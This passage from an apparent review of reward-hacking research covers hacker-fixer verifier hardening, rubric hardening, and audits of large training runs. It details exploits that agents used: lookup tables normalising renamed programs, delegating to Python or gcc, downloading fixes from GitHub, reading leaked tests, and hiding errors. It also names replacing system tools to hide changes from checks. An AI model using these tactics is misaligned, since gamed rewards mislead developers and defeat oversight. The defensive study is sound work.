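Honest success fell further on SETA, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The SETA repairs reduced Opus 5's uninformed attacks from 90.1% to 35.1%.

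### A larger gap in ability

Both papers call their approach weak-to-strong hardening, because a weaker model's repairs have to withstand a stronger attacker. The gaps they tested between weaker and stronger models were modest. Flash and Pro are from roughly the same generation, as are Luna and Sol. Neither paper tested a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The results for the three attackers in the October paper give little basis for predicting how repairs would affect stronger ones. Repairs removed about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes in informed attacks on Terminal-Bench, 40% of Sol's and 36% of Opus 5's, which might mean that repairs work less well against better attackers. But in uninformed attacks, repairs removed a larger share of Sol's and Opus 5's successes than of Gemini's.

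The difference between informed and uninformed attacks may better indicate how a stronger model would perform. A much stronger model might guess most of what Opus 5 had to read, so its success rate without access could be closer to 63% than to 12%. An agent in training can also learn from the scores of thousands of attempts, while these attackers had three tries at each task. Neither paper tested this by training an agent on the repaired tasks.

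The loop can also repair only some tasks. Both teams excluded tasks that the weaker model couldn't solve, because they couldn't have checked that honest solutions still passed after a repair. In October, the weaker model's solver could see a reference solution during this initial check, which helps, but the later check on each repair required a solution produced without one. The excluded tasks probably include many of the hardest, where exploits may make up most of the passes, as in the toy model.

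Some tasks can't be repaired by editing the verifier. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Tasks without a test suite

Programs can't easily check whether a medical report or an essay is good, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge marks as met or not met. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the loop to rubrics written by a language model. An attacker writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a judge confirms that the answer is bad, and another model revises the rubric. For example, if the only criterion is that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric adds a criterion about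 the city's location.

Rubrics revised over up to seven rounds picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. When Yang and colleagues had the attacker only describe possible flaws, without writing an answer that exploited them, accuracy was 71.7%, and on two of the nine sets of questions it was lower than with the original rubrics. This matters for premortems and other methods that ask people to list what might go wrong, because a list of suspected flaws can lead to harmful repairs if nobody checks that the flaws are real.

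*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to tasks and rubrics that a model had written for training. The attacker wrote an answer that was as useless as possible while still scoring well, and the same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. Nearly 99% of the rubrics were hackable, but the threshold was low. A rubric counted as hackable unless the honest answer scored at least 0.20 higher than the useless one, on a scale where meeting all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones earns 1. About a third of the 12,147 exploits contained false statements that no criterion penalised, and another third relied on loosely worded criteria.

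Dai and colleagues then trained models on the repaired tasks and tested them on medical questions with rubrics written by doctors. Adding the attacker to a system that already revised its own tasks and rubrics raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score by 2.7 points. Because doctors wrote the test rubrics, this is some evidence that the repairs helped with the intended task and not just the proxy. The score rose even though the system allowed at most two repairs per task and kept the tasks that the attacker could still exploit.

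Neither study had a stronger model attack the finished rubrics, so neither has a result comparable to the falls from 39% to 17% or from 69.9% to 12.1%. The method also has weaker checks for rubrics than for test suites. With a test suite, the loop can run an old exploit against a new verifier to see whether it still passes, although an AI judge may be needed to decide whether a passing solution was honest. For rubrics, AI judges decide both whether an answer meets the criteria and whether it is good. If a judge wrongly rates a good answer as bad, the next version of the rubric may penalise similar answers, a limitation Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

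## Two training runs that audited their environments first

The attackers that tested Zhong and colleagues' hacker-fixer loop got only a few tries at each task. A model in training gets far more, and the training rewards whatever works. In late 2026, the developers General Reasoning and Xiaomi each described how they had searched their environments for loopholes before a large training run and what they did about cheating during the run.

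### 305 fixes after launch

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in teams. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others. They share files, a message board and a single reward. The run covered 147 environments, including software projects, trading simulations and games. It lasted 200 steps, with about 3,200 attempts per step at first and 14,400 by the end, so the total was between 640,000 and 2.9 million attempts.

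The team audited the environments before launch, then audited the training records every one to three days, covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each time. They used scripts to find sessions lost to crashes, impossible results (such as two final grades in one session), and suspicious commands (such as reading the grader's files or downloading from sites that host code). The team also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and reconstructed the work submitted in the three best sessions of each environment to see what it really did.

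Looking for identical scores can reveal an exploit that nobody has guessed. One task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a program format that web browsers use. In 53 of 225 sessions, the final score was exactly 28.74. A program that prints "error" for every input earns that score, which is 75% of the best honest result.

During the run, the team made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, which hold the code that defines the environments. Many of the fixes were unrelated to loopholes. For instance, the team fixed crashes that ended sessions in 49 environments, and wrong grades or broken tasks in 34.

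The most common loophole was a leaked reference answer, which the team found in 60 environments, about 41% of the total. The leaks mostly came through feedback, through extra data attached to a tool's output, or through error messages meant to help agents try again. In SWE-rebench V2, a public set of coding tasks, every failed submission returned the names of all the hidden tests and whether each had passed. Zarov and colleagues counted the environments that had a loophole but don't report how often agents took advantage of one.

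### A Rust server that ran Python

Some of the environments require agents to rebuild a well-known piece of software from scratch in a particular programming language. In one, the agents had to write a version of the database Redis in Rust. One submission was a Rust program that started a server written in Python.

The designers had expected something like this, so the grader was supposed to run each submission in a restricted compartment where it couldn't call other software. But the tool that creates the compartment always failed on these machines, and the grader then ran the submission with full access and gave no warning. A copy of Python also remained on the machine, outside the folders where the system normally looks for programs.

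A reviewer who read the design would have found both the loophole and a defence against it. To learn that the defence didn't work, the reviewer would have had to test it, for example by submitting a Rust program that starts Python and checking whether the grader rejected it.

Agents found other ways to pass the work to existing software. A C compiler produced programs that called gcc, a standard compiler. A Markdown parser written in Go was a copy of an existing library under a new name. A Python version of Git, which records a project's history, left the hardest merges to another tool.

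The team responded by checking how a program is built instead of relying on restrictions while it runs. In Rust, the build now forbids "unsafe" code, which could get around the other checks, and the grader rejects any finished program that can start another one. The team also removes Python and searches every file on the machine for remaining copies, whatever their names. These checks target any delegation of work to other programs, so the team doesn't have to predict which program an agent will call next.

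### A table of answers that survived renaming

Another task was to write a C compiler. The agents could see the test programs and use gcc, because the set-up needs it for the last stages of compiling. An agent could therefore run gcc on every test program, store the results, and submit a "compiler" that just looked them up.

The designers had foreseen this too, so they also graded each compiler on copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing, where a table that matched on the exact text would fail.

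One agent built a lookup table that ignored these changes. Before looking up a program, the agent's code removed the comments and spacing and replaced every name with a placeholder. Both "total = total + 1" and "x = x + 1" then become "NAME = NAME + 1" and lead to the same stored answer. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, more than four times the 289 that the best honest compiler had scored.

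The team then changed the code in ways that renaming doesn't cover, such as adding unnecessary parentheses or writing numbers in another form. For example, "x = (x + 0x1)" means the same as "x = x + 1" but no longer matches the stored version. The share of programs that the table missed rose from 0% to 98.6%. But the table was built to defeat the old alterations, and an agent trained against the new ones could learn to remove parentheses too. Zarov and colleagues say the complete fix is to generate new test programs for every build.

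### From the project's history to GitHub

Gui explains that people who build coding tasks from bugs a project has already fixed usually copy the project's entire history and reset the files to a date before the fix. If they process the copy carelessly, it still contains the later history, including the fix. In two public sets of tasks, SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, an agent could list the later changes with a single command. In SWE-smith, the creators had added the bug to a working project as an uncommitted change, so an agent could remove it by telling Git to restore the original.

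Zarov and colleagues rebuilt the repositories so that agents could no longer reach anything later than the starting point. In one audit after the rebuild, 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions had instead downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. These sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42, and received about 87% of the total reward in the sample (13.9 of 16.0 points). The two groups may have had different tasks, so downloading may not explain the whole difference in average reward.

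Released models also switch to another route when someone blocks the first. The team couldn't always cut off the internet, because some tasks need to download other software. It built a filter outside the agents' machines that allows or blocks particular addresses, which took more knowledge than it might seem. For example, the public download service for Go packages will supply any later version of the project the agent is supposed to fix. It also supplies other people's copies of the project, so the filter has to block those by name too.

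### The most thorough auditor

Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of problem were first found in training records rather than in code review. This is plausible because the policy made so many attempts, 16 each time a task came up.

With both the Rust server and the compiler, people had foreseen the general loophole and built a defence, but the policy found a flaw in it. A review that listed "the program may call other software" and "the agent may store the answers" would have scored well on coverage, but both exploits would still have worked.

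But people still have to notice the exploits a policy finds. They noticed these because their scripts flagged something odd or because they examined the highest-scoring sessions. An exploit that earned an ordinary score without any unusual commands could have escaped these checks. Training also does little to push a policy toward loopholes like the duplicate payment requests in Abrich's audit of AppWorld, which earn no more reward than legitimate solutions.

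The team found at least one flaw by simulation. In a cryptography task, a program must accept valid test cases and reject invalid ones, and the score for each group of cases was the product of the two success rates. A program that accepts everything gets 1 × 0 = 0, as it should, but one that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In the team's simulation, a coin-flipping program would have earned about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial version of the reference program. A better formula adds the two rates and subtracts 1, which gives both programs zero.

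The paper also describes an exploit that the team hasn't seen any agent use. Some checks run on the agent's own machine with ordinary system tools, and an agent could replace several of these tools at once with versions that hide its changes. The team keeps its logs elsewhere and expects that searching them would reveal the replacements. Measuring foresight requires written predictions like this one, but the paper has too few to score.

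The paper doesn't list what the audits before launch caught, so no one can calculate their coverage. Many of the public environments were added to the run after it started, so those audits may never have covered them.

The run is also weak evidence on whether stronger optimizers find more loopholes. Zarov and colleagues write that the real test came as the agents grew more capable, but they don't report how the rate of cheating changed over the 200 steps. A trend would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the team kept repairing and adding environments and raised the time limit per attempt from two hours to just over five.

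### What a checklist could have caught

Zarov and colleagues divide the loopholes into six categories and count the environments that needed at least one fix in each category. The last column of the table is a judgment made in hindsight and isn't from the paper.

| Category | Example | Environments | Could a checklist have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | Feedback names the hidden tests | 60 | Yes |
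| Constant answers that score well | "Error" for every input | 16 | Yes |
| Poor reward design | Losing a game pays as much as winning | 11 | Yes |
| Delegation | A "Rust" server runs Python | 15 | Partly |
| Recoverable solutions | The project's history contains the fix | 14 | Partly |
| Lookup tables | Stored answers for the test programs | 2 | Only the general idea |

The counts add up to 118, and the top three rows account for 87, or 74%. This share is only a rough guide, because an environment with several loopholes can be counted more than once. It still suggests that most of the affected environments had simple flaws, although the three most memorable exploits came from the other rows.

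Checklists did little to help people reading documents and code in the software inspection experiments, but an environment designer can turn many checklist items into programs that run automatically. A script can check for leaks by searching everything the agent receives for the reference answer. It can check whether constant answers earn reward by submitting an empty file, a program that always passes and one that always fails, and confirming that they all score about zero.

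Such a test would have caught a serious flaw in a graphics task. The agents had to write a driver that compiles shaders (small programs for drawing images). In 93% of the visible compilation tests, the correct result was a failed compilation, so a driver that rejected every shader passed all of those. This trick supplied about 80% of the points in each of the three best sessions, which scored 0.71 to 0.76, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. In a chemistry task, agents had to name the ingredients for making a given molecule. Naming the molecule itself earned 0.67, more than honest but wrong answers earned on average. A script that submitted the given molecule as the answer would have revealed this.

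A checklist would have helped less with the middle rows. It could include deleting later history and restricting internet access, but probably not the fact that Go's download service supplies later versions of the same project. For the lookup table, no one could know that renaming wasn't enough until someone had tried hard to beat the renamed copies.

Some leaks come from the model itself. In a cricket-betting environment, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% expected if the market odds were accurate. Zarov and colleagues think the model may have remembered results from its earlier training data. A reviewer who read only the environment's code would not find such a leak.

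The repairs introduced faults in 23 environments, such as checks that blocked honest work or graders that hid results, and the team had to correct them. The team now measures false alarms on real sessions and has some checks record a warning instead of blocking.

### An agent told to hack

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a more systematic search before training. Xiaomi trained two models with about 25,000 attempts per step, mostly at coding tasks. In early experiments, its models had tended to look up existing fixes. When the task was to repair pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, an agent installed a later version and read the fix in its code.

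Before the final run, Xiaomi trained the models on examples in which MiMo recognises such a mistake and goes back to the task. It also deleted later history and leftover files that could reveal a solution, blocked network access to published fixes, and told the agents not to look for existing solutions.

Xiaomi then had a separate "hack agent" attack the environments. It gave the agent examples of exploits from the early experiments and had it look for new ones as well. The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that the clean-up had missed. Xiaomi fixed these and ran the agent again, which exposed more weaknesses, and repeated the process until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

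The attacker found loopholes that training had not, which seems to contradict the lesson from Avalon-M1. But an agent told to cheat searches for loopholes from the start, while a policy in training has to try an exploit before the reward can reinforce it. The early experiments may also have been too short for the policy to find these loopholes. Or the policy might never have used them, in which case the hack agent found real loopholes but predicted training poorly. Xiaomi doesn't report a run on the unrepaired environments that could settle this.

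As in the hacker-fixer loop, a failed search doesn't rule out exploits that a stronger agent could find, so Xiaomi kept auditing the attempts during training.

### What the 2% counts

During training, an AI grader compared attempts at the same coding task and looked for evidence that any of them relied on a leaked or outside answer. When it confirmed that an attempt had, it set that attempt's reward to zero. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass the tests, one of them by copying a leaked fix. Training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, which is 4/16, or 0.25. The copied solution's reward of 1 is 0.75 above average, so training would make copying more likely. After the grader changes that reward to zero, the average is 3/16, or about 0.19, and the copied solution is 0.19 below it, so training makes copying less likely.

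Confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run for both models. With 25,000 attempts per step, that could still mean up to about 500 confirmed cases in each step. The low rate can't be credited to the hack agent alone, because the special training examples, the clean-up, the instructions and the grader's penalties could all have reduced cheating. Xiaomi didn't test them separately.

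The 2% also leaves out anything the grader missed. If Xiaomi's grader did no better than the transcript reviewers in ImpossibleBench, which caught 42% to 65% of the cheating on real software projects, a detected rate of 2% would mean an actual rate of 3% to 5%. Xiaomi's grader may do better, because it sees all the attempts at a task together and can run its own tests. But any copying it misses still earns the full reward, so training could favour the kinds of cheating that are hardest to detect.

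The grader's definition of a hack is also narrow. Xiaomi found that policies trained without the grader increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation. These behaviors can help a program pass tests without making it better, but they don't involve a leaked answer. Policies trained with the grader tended to write smaller and more precise patches, which suggests the grader discouraged some of these behaviors too. The grader also examined only part of the coding work. If the 2% is a share of all attempts in the run, the rate among the attempts it examined was higher.

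Xiaomi doesn't say how many loopholes the hack agent found or how many more were discovered during training, so readers can't calculate the agent's coverage either.

Zarov and colleagues provide a partial outside check, because they trained on coding environments that Xiaomi had released to the public. In 519 of 2,698 tasks, or 19%, the reference solution was still in the project's main branch, the standard version of its code, where an agent could read it. Xiaomi's clean-up and hack agent were meant to find simple leaks like this. The leak shows that a developer with a careful procedure still released flawed tasks. But the hack agent may not have failed, because Xiaomi doesn't say that the released environments went through the same screening as those in its own run.

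### Deleting tasks and blocking commands

Two other developers described similar precautions in late 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a run of more than 100 million attempts. For command-line tasks, Reflection gave an adversarial agent a list of known types of reward hack and told it to earn full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. Reflection then deleted every task the agent hacked, and deleted more when new hacks appeared in training.

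For software engineering tasks, Reflection had a reviewing agent write down what a correct solution must do before it saw the hidden tests. The agent then checked whether the tests covered each requirement and tried to write wrong solutions that would pass. An exploit counted only if an agent could discover it without seeing the hidden tests. This rule may exclude loopholes that a policy could find by chance over many attempts. In the hacker-fixer loop, repairs were better when the attacker could read the verifier.

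Repairing a task can introduce a faulty test that rejects honest work. Deleting the task avoids that risk but also removes whatever it could have taught. Reflection cut its pool from several million tasks to nearly one million, though it deleted many for being too easy, unclear or broken. It also dropped command-line tasks that a strong model failed to solve in several attempts. In the toy model, exploits make up most of the passes on very hard tasks, so this filter probably reduced hacking too, but also removed some of the hardest legitimate problems.

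IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes rules that block forbidden commands while an agent is working. IQuest Research bases these rules on hacks it has already observed, and a blocked agent gets an explanation so that it can continue without the forbidden material. These rules can't stop the first use of a new exploit, and a blocked agent may look for another route. IQuest Research therefore also audits finished attempts and excludes confirmed hacks from training. In describing these checks, neither developer reports how many loopholes it found before training and how many it found during training, so the checks' coverage is unknown too.
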